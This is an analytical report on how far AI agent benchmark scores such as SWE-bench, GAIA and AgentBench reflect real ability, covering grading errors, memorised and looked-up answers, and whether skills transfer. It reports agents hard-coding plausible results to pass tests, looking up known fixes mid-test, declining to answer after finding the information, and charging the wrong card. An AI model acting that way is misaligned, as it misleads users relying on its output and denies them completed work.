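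*H2O.ai tops the General AI Assistant test*, a post by a company that competes on GAIA, reports a similar figure, with errors or ambiguities in about 5% of the answers. The post applies this figure to the withheld questions too, though outsiders can't see those answers. If that figure is right, an agent that answered every question correctly would score about 95%, and the top leaderboard entry, at 93.36%, could raise its score very little by answering more questions correctly.

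### Failures that do damage

A grader can also correctly mark a task as failed without measuring how much harm the failure would cause. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* points out that benchmarks for web agents give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details while attempting the task. In the transcripts examined for the paper, agents took actions that would have had serious consequences in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

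A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a successful booking saves a company $10 of staff time, a declined booking costs nothing, and a booking on the wrong card costs $300 to put right. Then, over 100 bookings:

value = successes × $10 − harmful failures × $300

Two agents that each make 80 of 100 bookings correctly both score 80%, even if the first declines the remaining 20 and the second declines 17 and charges three to the wrong card. If a correct booking saves $10 and a wrong charge costs $300, the first agent saves $800 and the second loses $100. These dollar figures are invented, but the second agent is worth less whenever one harmful failure costs much more than one success saves, which is common when an agent handles money or customer data.

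Pass-or-fail grading can encourage riskier behaviour. AssistantBench, the web research benchmark, tells agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this instruction so cautiously that it declined to answer after finding the right information, which lowered its accuracy. Other agents gained accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of completing the search. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote a plausible result directly into their code to pass the tests, so someone relying on that code could mistake a made-up number for a calculated one.

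SWE-bench also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones. A patch that changes nothing and a patch that corrupts a user's files both count as unresolved. GAIA mostly avoids this problem because its agents only read and calculate. Princeton's reliability page for GAIA, which scores safety separately from accuracy, gives all 15 agents at least 0.99 for overall safety. Those scores are weak evidence that the same agents would be safe sending emails or making payments.

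### Which error is larger

For the models METR studied, SWE-bench Verified scores appear to overstate the share of usable work, because lenient grading raises them more than faulty rejections lower them. Suppose that agents had solved all of OpenAI's 82 faulty problems as well as the human developers did, and that the tests had rejected all those solutions. Correcting this would raise the normalised merge rate by 16.4 points and still leave about 8 of the 24.2 points unexplained. That assumption is far too generous to the agents, because they passed some of the faulty problems and many of their failed patches were bad. The calculation also assumes that faulty problems are as common in METR's three projects as in the whole benchmark. The similar test scores on the two sets make this plausible but don't prove it.

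Faulty rejections can't lower the newest models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by much. A model that scores 96% has failed only 20 of the 500 problems, so its score can be at most 4 points too low for this reason, but maintainers might reject any number of its 480 passing solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already wrote better code than its predecessor, and the models of 2026 may well write better code than those METR studied, but a higher test score doesn't establish that they do. On SWE-bench Pro, where the best scores are near 80%, faulty rejections could still lower those scores by up to about 20 points.

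A team that wants to measure the gap on its own projects could repeat METR's method on a small scale. Its usual reviewers would judge a few dozen agent patches that passed the tests, mixed with some older human patches, with all authors' names removed. Without the human patches as a baseline, METR would have attributed the full 34.9 points to the agents, when about 11 of those points reflect how often maintainers rejected work that their own projects had already merged.

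## Answers seen in training or found during the test

Even with a flawless grader, an agent can pass a bug-fixing test without working out the fix itself. It may remember the fix from training, or find it in the test environment or on the web. A company then learns little about how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to it because many developers train models on public code.

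### What models remember

OpenAI tested whether models had memorized SWE-bench Verified problems in the February 2026 study that led it to abandon the benchmark. For each problem, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2's chat version, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reveal those details. It could change its approach after every reply and write the opening words of the other model's answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. Because GPT-5 could give away the answer in its questions, another judge checked the strongest cases for this, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

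All three models reproduced details they had not been given:

- GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of an issue title, about a Django login function that queries the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that the human fix had added. The condition also covers a missing password, which the title doesn't mention.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task ID. It described the issue, in which Django accepts usernames that end in a line break, and wrote the corrected pattern for checking usernames.
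- Claude Opus 4.5 received a task ID and a short description of a change to the astronomy library Astropy. It named the file and function, and quoted a comment and the code beneath it.

The Opus example shows that the model had memorized some of Astropy's code, but not necessarily the fix. The gold patch deletes the lines that Opus quoted, so they were part of Astropy's public code before the fix.

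GPT-5.2 passed the problem django-14725 with help from memory. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and decided to implement it. An agent without this knowledge could have solved the user's problem with a parameter called `allow_new` and still failed the tests. Models can't get this kind of help with a company's unfinished software, because the release notes for it don't exist yet.

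OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems produced strong evidence of memorization. The same procedure found rarer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete patch from memory.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested ten models' memory by giving them the text of an issue and the name of the project, then asking which file contained the bug. The models couldn't see any code or a list of files. The table shows how often the two most accurate models named a correct file. The "filtered" columns leave out issues whose text contains a file path or an import statement, which could reveal the answer.

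| Source of the issues | o3 | o3, filtered | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 73% | 66% |
| Rest of SWE-bench (sample of 200) | 69% | 63% | 71% | 65% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% | 56% | 47% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% | 56% | 42% |

(The paper's text gives a maximum of 53% for the seven other projects, slightly below the values in its own chart.)

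The 76% alone is weak evidence that the models had seen these particular bugs, because a model can know how a popular project organises its files without having seen a given bug. The drop to 59% is more informative. The newer issues come from the same projects, so the drop suggests that the models remembered specific issues, or at least the code as it stood at the time. But projects move and rename files, so memory of an old layout would help less with newer issues even if the model had never seen a benchmark answer.

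Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, used a stricter measure and found a wider gap. Given only the issue text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet named every file changed in the human fix for 63% to 65% of Verified issues, compared with 12% of issues from five other popular Python projects and 8% to 19% of recent issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new problems.

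Part of that gap probably comes from the measure, since naming every file is harder when a fix changes several. When naming one correct file was enough, the models succeeded on 71% to 73% of Verified issues, about 44% of those from the other projects and 30% to 39% of those from SWE-rebench. When the models also received a list of the project's files, they did as well on SWE-rebench's January 2025 issues (82% to 87%) as on Verified (82% to 84%), but still did worse on the September issues (70% to 74%). A working agent can list a repository's files itself, so memory may give it less of an advantage once it has done so.

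### How many points memory adds

A model that remembers a problem might have solved it anyway, so proof of exposure doesn't reveal how much the score has gained. The gain depends on three quantities:

gain = share of tasks exposed × (success rate on them with exposure − success rate on the same tasks without it)

Suppose a model remembers 30% of the tasks but would have solved 90% of those without remembering them (both figures are invented). Memory can then add at most 3 percentage points to its score. The share it would have solved anyway is the hardest to measure, because that requires an otherwise identical model that has never seen the tasks.

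In OpenAI's study, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If it solved all 31 from memory, memory added 6.2 points to its score. This estimate is rough, because some of the solutions may have been good guesses, and memory may also have helped it solve fair problems.

The same uncertainty affects newer models. If OpenAI is right about the roughly 82 faulty problems, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 62 of them to average 96.0%. It may have memorized what the tests required, or it may be better than older models at predicting what a project's developers would do.

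*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect by disguising the problems. A program rewords the issue, renames the project's files, functions and classes (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), changes the order of definitions within files, and rewrites the code near the bug without changing its behavior. The program translates the agent's commands back into the original names, so the bug and the tests stay the same.

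| Model | Original problems | Disguised problems | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 problems) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's drop isn't comparable with the others, because Chen and colleagues tested Gemini only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of exposure. For the other three models, the new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0. The agents also had to search much more. In one Django problem, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch.

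The disguise might make the problems harder. To check, the researchers disguised 110 SWE-rebench problems newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and the model solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but 17.3% is only 19 problems. A drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five problems, and random variation could mask that in a set this small.

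The disguise also removes the benefit of general familiarity with Django's names, so the drop doesn't measure only remembered answers. That familiarity would help at a company that builds its website with Django. For a company with its own unpublished code, the disguised score is probably the better guide. However, the reworded issue still describes the same bug, so a model might recognise it and remember the fix. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, and the effect on those could be larger or smaller.

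### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent that has not memorized a test answer from training may still look it up during the test. The transcripts behind *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* include eight cases on AssistantBench in which agents found a reference answer online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. The team's automated search of the transcripts could have missed other cases.

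The prompt in the customer-service scaffold the project used had real benchmark problems among its examples, and this data leak invalidated the scaffold. The scaffold's developers had published the scaffold with the benchmark, and the project team noticed the leak only after paying for the runs.

SWE-bench had a similar fault. Its containers include the project's change history, which a developer would normally have too. In some containers, that history continued past the date of the issue and included the human fix. The maintainers have since removed the later changes, but older copies of the containers may still include them.

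*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, measures how much access to answers affects scores. It compares ordinary runs with runs in which the agent had no project history and almost no internet access. On SWE-bench Pro, the restrictions hardly changed an older Claude model's score but lowered some newer models' scores by well over 10 points. Scores for OpenAI's models generally fell less.

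Another model read the transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8's ordinary runs and judged that the agent had looked up the known fix in well over half of its successes. But the restrictions lowered its score by less than a fifth. The agent could apparently solve most of those problems without looking up the fix, so counting the lookups would greatly exaggerate how much they raised its score.

Cursor stands to benefit from these results because it promotes its own benchmark, built from non-public code. But its own model lost the most points on SWE-bench Pro, so the results don't make its products look good. Some of the losses may come from blocking legitimate help, such as online documentation.

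A developer who looks up a bug and finds that the library's maintainers have already fixed it should normally use their fix. A score that includes such lookups may be a reasonable guide to how an agent performs on widely used public software, but it will overstate how well the agent fixes bugs in a company's own code.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated the effect for web research agents on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent Tongyi Deep Research came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 90% of the questions where its searches showed no sign of the benchmark and 84% of those where they led only to benchmark-related sites. By the formula above, finding the answers added between 1 and 3 points to its score, assuming that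 those questions were as hard as the others. The largest effect the paper reports on any of the six benchmarks is about 4%.

### GAIA's public answers

Agents may be able to answer some GAIA questions by recalling the answers from training or looking them up during the test. The answers to the public questions can be downloaded, so any later model may have been trained on them. Agents also need the live web to answer many of the questions, so testers can't prevent lookups by cutting off web access. Hugging Face asks people not to repost the public questions or train models on them, but it can't enforce this.

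Hugging Face closed the leaderboard for these questions because it was "no longer informative". It doesn't elaborate, but anyone could have scored 100% by submitting the published answers. Scores achieved without those answers may also have become too high to distinguish between the best agents.

Princeton's GAIA scores are lower than the best score on the questions whose answers are withheld. Exposure to public answers can't explain this gap, because it would raise Princeton's scores.

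Blocking the page with the answers would help, but copies can appear elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found exposed medical questions on forums, study sites and exam-preparation pages. They recommend isolated environments, private test sets and published records of what each agent searched for and read. Full isolation would defeat GAIA's purpose, so publishing search records is more practical, and it would let a reviewer check whether the agent opened a page that contained the answer.

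Withholding the answers to 300 of GAIA's questions prevents direct copying but also makes errors harder to find. The audit that corrected nine of GAIA's stored answers could check only the public ones. The 300 questions are public, so a developer could pay people to answer them and train a model on the results. Developers can also submit a system repeatedly and keep the changes that raise its score. After enough attempts, the system may suit those questions unusually well, even though its developers haven't seen the official answers.

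### New problems and old ones

SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench address memorisation by continually adding recent GitHub issues. A model can't have memorised a fix that didn't exist when it was trained. The fix usually exists by the time of the test, though, because the benchmark takes its tests from the human solution, so the tester still has to stop the agent from finding the fix. New issues also go out of date quickly, since one from February may be in the training data of a model released in the autumn.

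The table compares scores on old and new problems for three models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives the Verified scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on both sets. The other SWE-rebench scores come from two AI-Radar news summaries, *SWE-rebench* for February 2026 and a report for January.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench | New problems |
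|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 51.7% | 48, January |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 65.3% | 57, February |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 60.9% | 57, February |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 17.3% | 110, March |

All three models did worse on the new problems, but these comparisons don't control for difficulty. Opus 4.6's score rose 13.6 points between January and February, about as much as the gap between its February score and its Verified score. With only 48 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way due to the choice of problems. The test also changed. AI Productivity reports that SWE-rebench replaced its 80-step limit with a limit on text length in February, and removed worked demonstrations from the prompt.

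GPT-5.4-mini is the most useful case because the same team tested it with the same scaffold on both sets. It scored 29.5 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, but disguising the old ones lowered its score by only 11.2 points. The remaining 18 points or so could be because the new problems are harder or because the model still used memorized answers on the disguised ones, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to contamination.

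Models' rankings seem to change less than their scores between old and new problems. Claude Opus 4.6 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on both, though its lead fell from 8.2 to 4.4 points. SWE-rebench also found that Gemini 3 Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 3 Pro on new problems, 57.6% to 56.5%, as it had in Google's tests on SWE-bench Verified. That 1.1-point difference could easily be chance, so the result is only weak support.

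The models of late 2026 are harder to compare in this way. Vals AI, which runs its own tests of models, reports that Claude Opus 5 solved 97% to 98% of the Verified problems that would take a person up to an hour, and 90% of the 42 that would take one to four hours. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) reports scores of 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 100 new problems written by practising engineers. Pigott withholds 76 of the problems to limit contamination.

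ExpertCrowd-SWE is much harder by design. Pigott selected tasks that current models found difficult, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. Its grader also gives partial credit, unlike SWE-bench's. The lower scores show that leading agents still have trouble with demanding programming work, but they don't show how much memorization contributes to the agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

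### A second score and an audit trail

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with its scores. The trail would cover how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the maintainers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would publish a second score for only those tasks.

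Developers disclose some of this in footnotes. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI mentions evidence of memorisation next to the SWE-bench Pro score on its GPT-5.5 launch page. Anthropic notes on its Claude Opus 4.7 page that its checks flagged some problems in three SWE-bench variants. Customers would learn more from a second score that excludes the flagged problems.

Outsiders can't calculate that score from OpenAI's audits. OpenAI published the share of tasks it found faulty in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, but Ganhotra notes that it did not publish its label for each task. Releasing the labels would take little work compared with the audits.

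If the leaderboard added a second score for the cleaner tasks, a difference between the two scores would not necessarily measure contamination, because those tasks might be easier or harder than the others. Models also memorize different problems, so a task that is clean for one model may not be clean for another or for its successor. The leaderboard would have to repeat its leak checks for each new model and show how its clean tasks compare with the rest in length and difficulty.

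Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, including those built on unpublished code. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but it didn't disclose what the test contains or how anyone checked it. Private tasks reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers, but customers can't verify the company's other claims about the test without an audit trail.

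## Whether skill in one environment carries over to others

An agent can solve a problem it has never seen and still rely on methods that work in only one test environment. If a bug report is new, the agent can't have memorized the fix, but it may already be familiar with the tools, the file layout and the grader. Using its score to predict how it will perform in real use assumes that its skill carries over when these change too.

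### How different the held-out tasks must be

Developers usually test whether an agent's skill carries over by using held-out tasks, which they keep out of training and development. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that the more general an agent is claimed to be, the more its held-out tasks must differ from the tasks available during development. They sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each had a suitable held-out set.

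| Claim about the agent | What the benchmark must hold out | Benchmarks that do so |
|---|---|---|
| It solves problems of exactly this kind | New problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| It does this task even when conditions change | Problems that differ from the familiar ones | 3 of 6 |
| It does any task in this field | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| It works across different fields | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

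These counts are generous, because Kapoor and colleagues gave credit to benchmarks whose creators had only announced a held-out set. Seven of the 17 benchmarks had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one.

WebArena, one of the benchmarks they examined closely, has 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The top agent in mid-2024, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than double the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper. STeP's developers had written fixed routines for the benchmark's tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, STeP added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This works until the site changes its addresses, and it doesn't help on a different site. The design suited the developers' aim of building routines for known tasks, but a company choosing a web agent from the leaderboard could easily have misread the score as evidence that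 STeP would do as well on other sites.

Kapoor and colleagues consider this kind of overfitting more serious than contamination because a developer can program knowledge of the test directly into the agent. They hold benchmark builders responsible for preventing it, since designing a benchmark without shortcuts is easier than inspecting every agent tested on it.

By their standard, SWE-bench, GAIA and AgentBench all support narrower claims than people tend to make from them:

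- **SWE-bench** tests a single task, and Kapoor and colleagues use solving a GitHub issue as an example of one. The problems in SWE-bench Verified are all public, so it holds nothing out. SWE-rebench's newer issues and SWE-bench Multilingual's other programming languages partly fill the gap. But to support a claim about software engineering in general, a benchmark would have to hold out whole tasks, such as reviewing a colleague's code or planning a move to a new database.
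- **GAIA** withholds the answers to 300 questions, but these are the same kind of question as the public ones. They are a fair test of whether an agent can answer more GAIA questions. They are much weaker evidence for a general AI assistant, which would also have to book the meeting or send the email.
- **AgentBench** covers more ground than either, with eight environments in its original version. However, developers can train agents in those same environments, so a high average may come from learning each of them separately.

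### Training on AgentBench's own environments

Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the leading models on AgentBench's function-calling leaderboard in the same five environments that the function-calling version tests. *AgentRL* (2025) describes how they started with open models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, and trained them by reinforcement learning.

The training problems were different from the test problems. For the household and shopping environments, the team used existing training sets. For the other three, it had OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 generate new problems, and added an outside collection of database questions. A correct result received a reward of 1, and a run that ended abnormally received a penalty of 0.2. Training lasted more than 1,000 steps.

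The table shows the 32-billion-parameter model's results before and after training. The last row gives its results on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a tool-use test that was not part of the training.

| Environment | Before training | After training | Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 32.1% | 94.5% | 69.0% |
| Database | 55.8% | 70.4% | 68.4% |
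| Knowledge graph | 33.8% | 77.0% | 64.4% |
| Operating system | 37.0% | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| Web shopping | 27.5% | 58.6% | 38.3% |
| Average of the five | 37.2% | 70.4% | 58.2% |
| BFCL (not in training) | 59.9% | 61.4% | – |

The model gained 33.2 points in the AgentBench environments it trained in and 1.5 points on BFCL. Most of the BFCL gain came from conversations with several turns, where its score rose from 16.2% to 19.2%. Zhang and colleagues see the BFCL gain as a sign of generalisation, and it may be one, but it is very small compared with the AgentBench gain.

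The lead over Claude is also less impressive than it looks from the averages, because three-quarters of it comes from the household text game and the simulated shop. On the operating-system tasks, which are probably the closest to paid work, the two models' scores differ by less than the margin of error.

Zhang and colleagues also trained five copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, each in only one environment, and tested every copy in all five environments. Bold figures mark the environment each copy trained in.

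| Trained in | Household | Database | Knowledge graph | Operating system | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 48.4% | 35.3% | 26.0% | 17.6% |
| Household | **89.7%** | 49.7% | 22.3% | 33.7% | 15.9% |
| Database | 0.2% | **73.9%** | 26.2% | 43.1% | 16.0% |
| Knowledge graph | 4.6% | 57.6% | **72.2%** | 40.3% | 19.5% |
| Operating system | 5.7% | 58.2% | 25.3% | **39.8%** | 22.0% |
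| Shopping | 0.0% | 57.9% | 30.7% | 40.1% | **60.3%** |

On average, a copy gained 40 points where it had trained and about 1 point in each of the other environments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on a single task fails to generalise. That is right for the household and knowledge graph tasks, where every copy trained elsewhere did worse than the untrained model. (Part of the drop on the knowledge graph may come from the test conditions. The trained models worked without the example that the team gave to commercial models, and the untrained model may have had one too.)

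But all five copies improved on the operating-system tasks, whichever environment they had trained in. The copy trained on databases did slightly better on these tasks than the one trained on operating systems. All five also improved on the database tasks, though the copy trained on household tasks improved only slightly. I suspect they all learned to send valid tool requests and to finish a run properly. These habits are also useful on a real computer, but they are a small part of most jobs.

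A single model trained in all five environments averaged 67.7%, almost the same as using the best specialist for each environment (67.8%). So one model can learn several environments without getting worse at any of them. This is useful to a developer, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because the team tested the model only in environments where it had trained.

### Training that carried over further

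Other projects report larger gains outside the training environment. In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a customer support agent in a simulated company that sells computer parts online. The agent has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including orders, warranties, support tickets and company policies. Some records are incomplete or have conflicting dates. In one kind of task, the agent has to check whether the parts a customer has chosen fit together, replace any that don't and work out the new price.

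Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task. During training, a language model checked the agent's final response against the list, and the reward was the share of criteria it met. To pass a task in the test, the agent had to meet every criterion. The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks, using each task once, and tested it on 150 held-out tasks from the same company. Its score on the held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%.

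They then tested the agent on benchmarks it had not trained on:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Simple | Single tool requests | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL Parallel | Several tool requests at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for a shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks in 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The τ²-Bench result is the least surprising, because both environments involve customer service for a shop. Toolathlon is a better test of transfer because its 108 tasks include grading students' assignments and managing servers. The agent gained 6.8 points there, more than half its gain on the company's own tasks. It also became more reliable, solving 17.6% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 9.3% before.

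The agent compared less well with other models on Toolathlon than in the simulated company where it was trained. On the company's held-out tasks, the trained GLM 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.5 (33.5%) and scored five times as high as Claude Haiku 4.5 (7.2%), a much smaller model. On Toolathlon, it placed between Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4. Skill from the training did carry over, but a buyer who judged the agent only by its score in the simulated company would have overrated it.

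Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which sells training data and environments and stands to benefit from their conclusion that realistic environments produce general skills. They haven't yet trained a model in a simpler version of the simulated company for comparison. Any training in tool use might have produced part of the gain.

*Skill2Env*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses many environments instead of one. The team started from more than 47,000 public "skills", packages of written instructions and sometimes scripts for a type of work, such as processing documents. They kept about 3,000 and had a language model build 2,963 tasks around them, with files, tools and graders. If a task was too easy for an agent, the model made it harder, for example by spreading the necessary facts over more files.

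DeepSeek-V4-Flash then attempted the tasks, and the team used 1,500 of its best runs as examples for a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The smaller model improved on all seven outside benchmarks, by 4.5 to 14.3 points, and its average rose from 36.6% to 45.0%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it went from 63.3% to 71.0%.

The model's gains on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also held up when Xu and colleagues changed the scaffold. It improved by 11.2 to 16.9 points with each of four scaffolds, including Claude Code, so it had not just learned to use one set of tools.

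Another possible explanation for these gains is that the smaller model was copying a better one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averages 54.4% on the same benchmarks, so its runs might have been good examples in almost any environment. Two of the paper's results suggest that copying doesn't explain all of the improvement. On Claw-Eval, a benchmark of autonomous tasks, DeepSeek scored lower (49.3%) than the smaller model had before training (55.8%), yet the smaller model still improved to 61.3%. The team also trained separate versions of the model on 500 runs from each of three stages as the tasks were made harder. The average score was 40.6% with the original tasks and 42.9% after two rounds of revision. Each version learned from the same number of DeepSeek's runs, so the harder tasks probably account for those 2.3 points. But the original tasks had already added about 4 points, which could have come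 mainly from copying DeepSeek.

In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent, AgentScaler, in many simulated environments. To build them, they collected over 30,000 programming interfaces, sorted them into more than 1,000 fields, and gave each field a database that the agent can read and change. AgentScaler learned from successful conversations with simulated users, first in general fields and then in specialised ones.

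The largest of three AgentScaler models scored higher than the Qwen3 model it started from on all five tests from τ-bench and τ²-Bench, with gains ranging from 2.0 points on airline tasks to 29.0 on telecom tasks. However, these benchmarks may have been fairly close to the training material. Fang and colleagues noticed that the databases their method generated for τ-bench's domains closely matched the official ones.

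The test outside the training conditions was the Chinese version of ACEBench, another benchmark of tool use. The largest model's overall score rose from 74.2% to 81.5%, although its score on one of the three parts fell by 3.4 points. Switching languages is a smaller change than moving from customer support to managing servers.

These projects suggest that transfer depends on what the agent trains on, but they use different models, training methods and tests, so it is hard to isolate the cause. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) studied this more directly and found that agents transferred better to unfamiliar environments after training in ones with more information to process and more planning to do. Adding small amounts of irrelevant material to what the agent observed also made it more robust in other fields. Tidy environments, which can make tests too easy, may therefore also be poor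 for training. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that training on several tasks helped, but reported promising transfer even from simpler environments to more complex ones.

All of these gains were measured on other benchmarks. Like the training environments, BFCL, Toolathlon and ACEBench have prepared tools and automatic graders, so an agent may carry over a general skill at taking such tests, such as sending well-formed requests and never stopping to ask a question. None of these training projects ran the more demanding check that Kapoor and colleagues propose, in which agents that lead a benchmark also attempt the real version of its tasks. For example, an agent that does well in a simulated shop would have to buy the same kinds of things on Amazon.

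The simulated computer-parts company can also lose its value as a test, because a developer could now raise its own model's score by training it there, as Zhang and colleagues did with AgentBench. Claude Opus 4.6 leads the test's current ranking of general models with 30.8%.

### What benchmark scores have in common

Most companies use general models trained on a huge range of material. A general model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Similarly, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists called the common element general intelligence. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this term describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities.

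Scores on different AI benchmarks are strongly correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies that found similar averages, 0.56 and 0.73.

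Ho, Denain and colleagues used this pattern to place models and benchmarks on a single scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Their formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The function σ is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and keeps the score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve flattens far above that point, so further improvement hardly changes the score.

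Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.77 for GPT-4o, 2.51 for o3 and 2.65 for GPT-5, with o3 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and an α of 3, the formula predicts scores of about 33%, 82% and 88%. Only the capability differs between models, so the formula cannot represent a model that is unusually good at coding.

The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula describes each model with one number and doesn't use release dates or the amount of computing power behind each model. Even so, it fit the scores very well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

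Epoch AI publishes and regularly updates the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model trained for one type of work can score low on the index and still be very good at that work.

A combined scale may also predict other results better than a single benchmark does. Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the prediction on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than guessing the average time horizon for every model. Few models had both a SWE-bench Verified score and a time horizon, so this could be partly due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely on SWE-bench Verified alone. METR's time horizons also come from test tasks,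 so even the 85% doesn't show how well the combined scale predicts results at work.

### What one number leaves out

Some of the scores that don't fit the formula follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability would predict, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests understanding of images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code and Google DeepMind on images.

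Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same data with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then further sums that capture what is left. The largest component accounts for about half of the variation. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, and SWE-bench Verified's weight is 0.23, not far below the highest of 0.30.

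The next component is much smaller, and Epoch AI calls its statistical significance borderline. Models rank high on it if they are good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer or working in a simulated company, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five are all Claude models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

Estimates of how much one factor explains vary with the data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. It concludes that many benchmarks measure the same thing, so adding another similar one provides little new information.

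More recent work separates agent skills from other capabilities. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives each model four capability values instead of one. The lab named one of them "Agentic Capabilities", after benchmarks that involve long tasks, including SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, a test based on paid freelance projects. The four values predicted scores left out of the fitting far better than a single value did.

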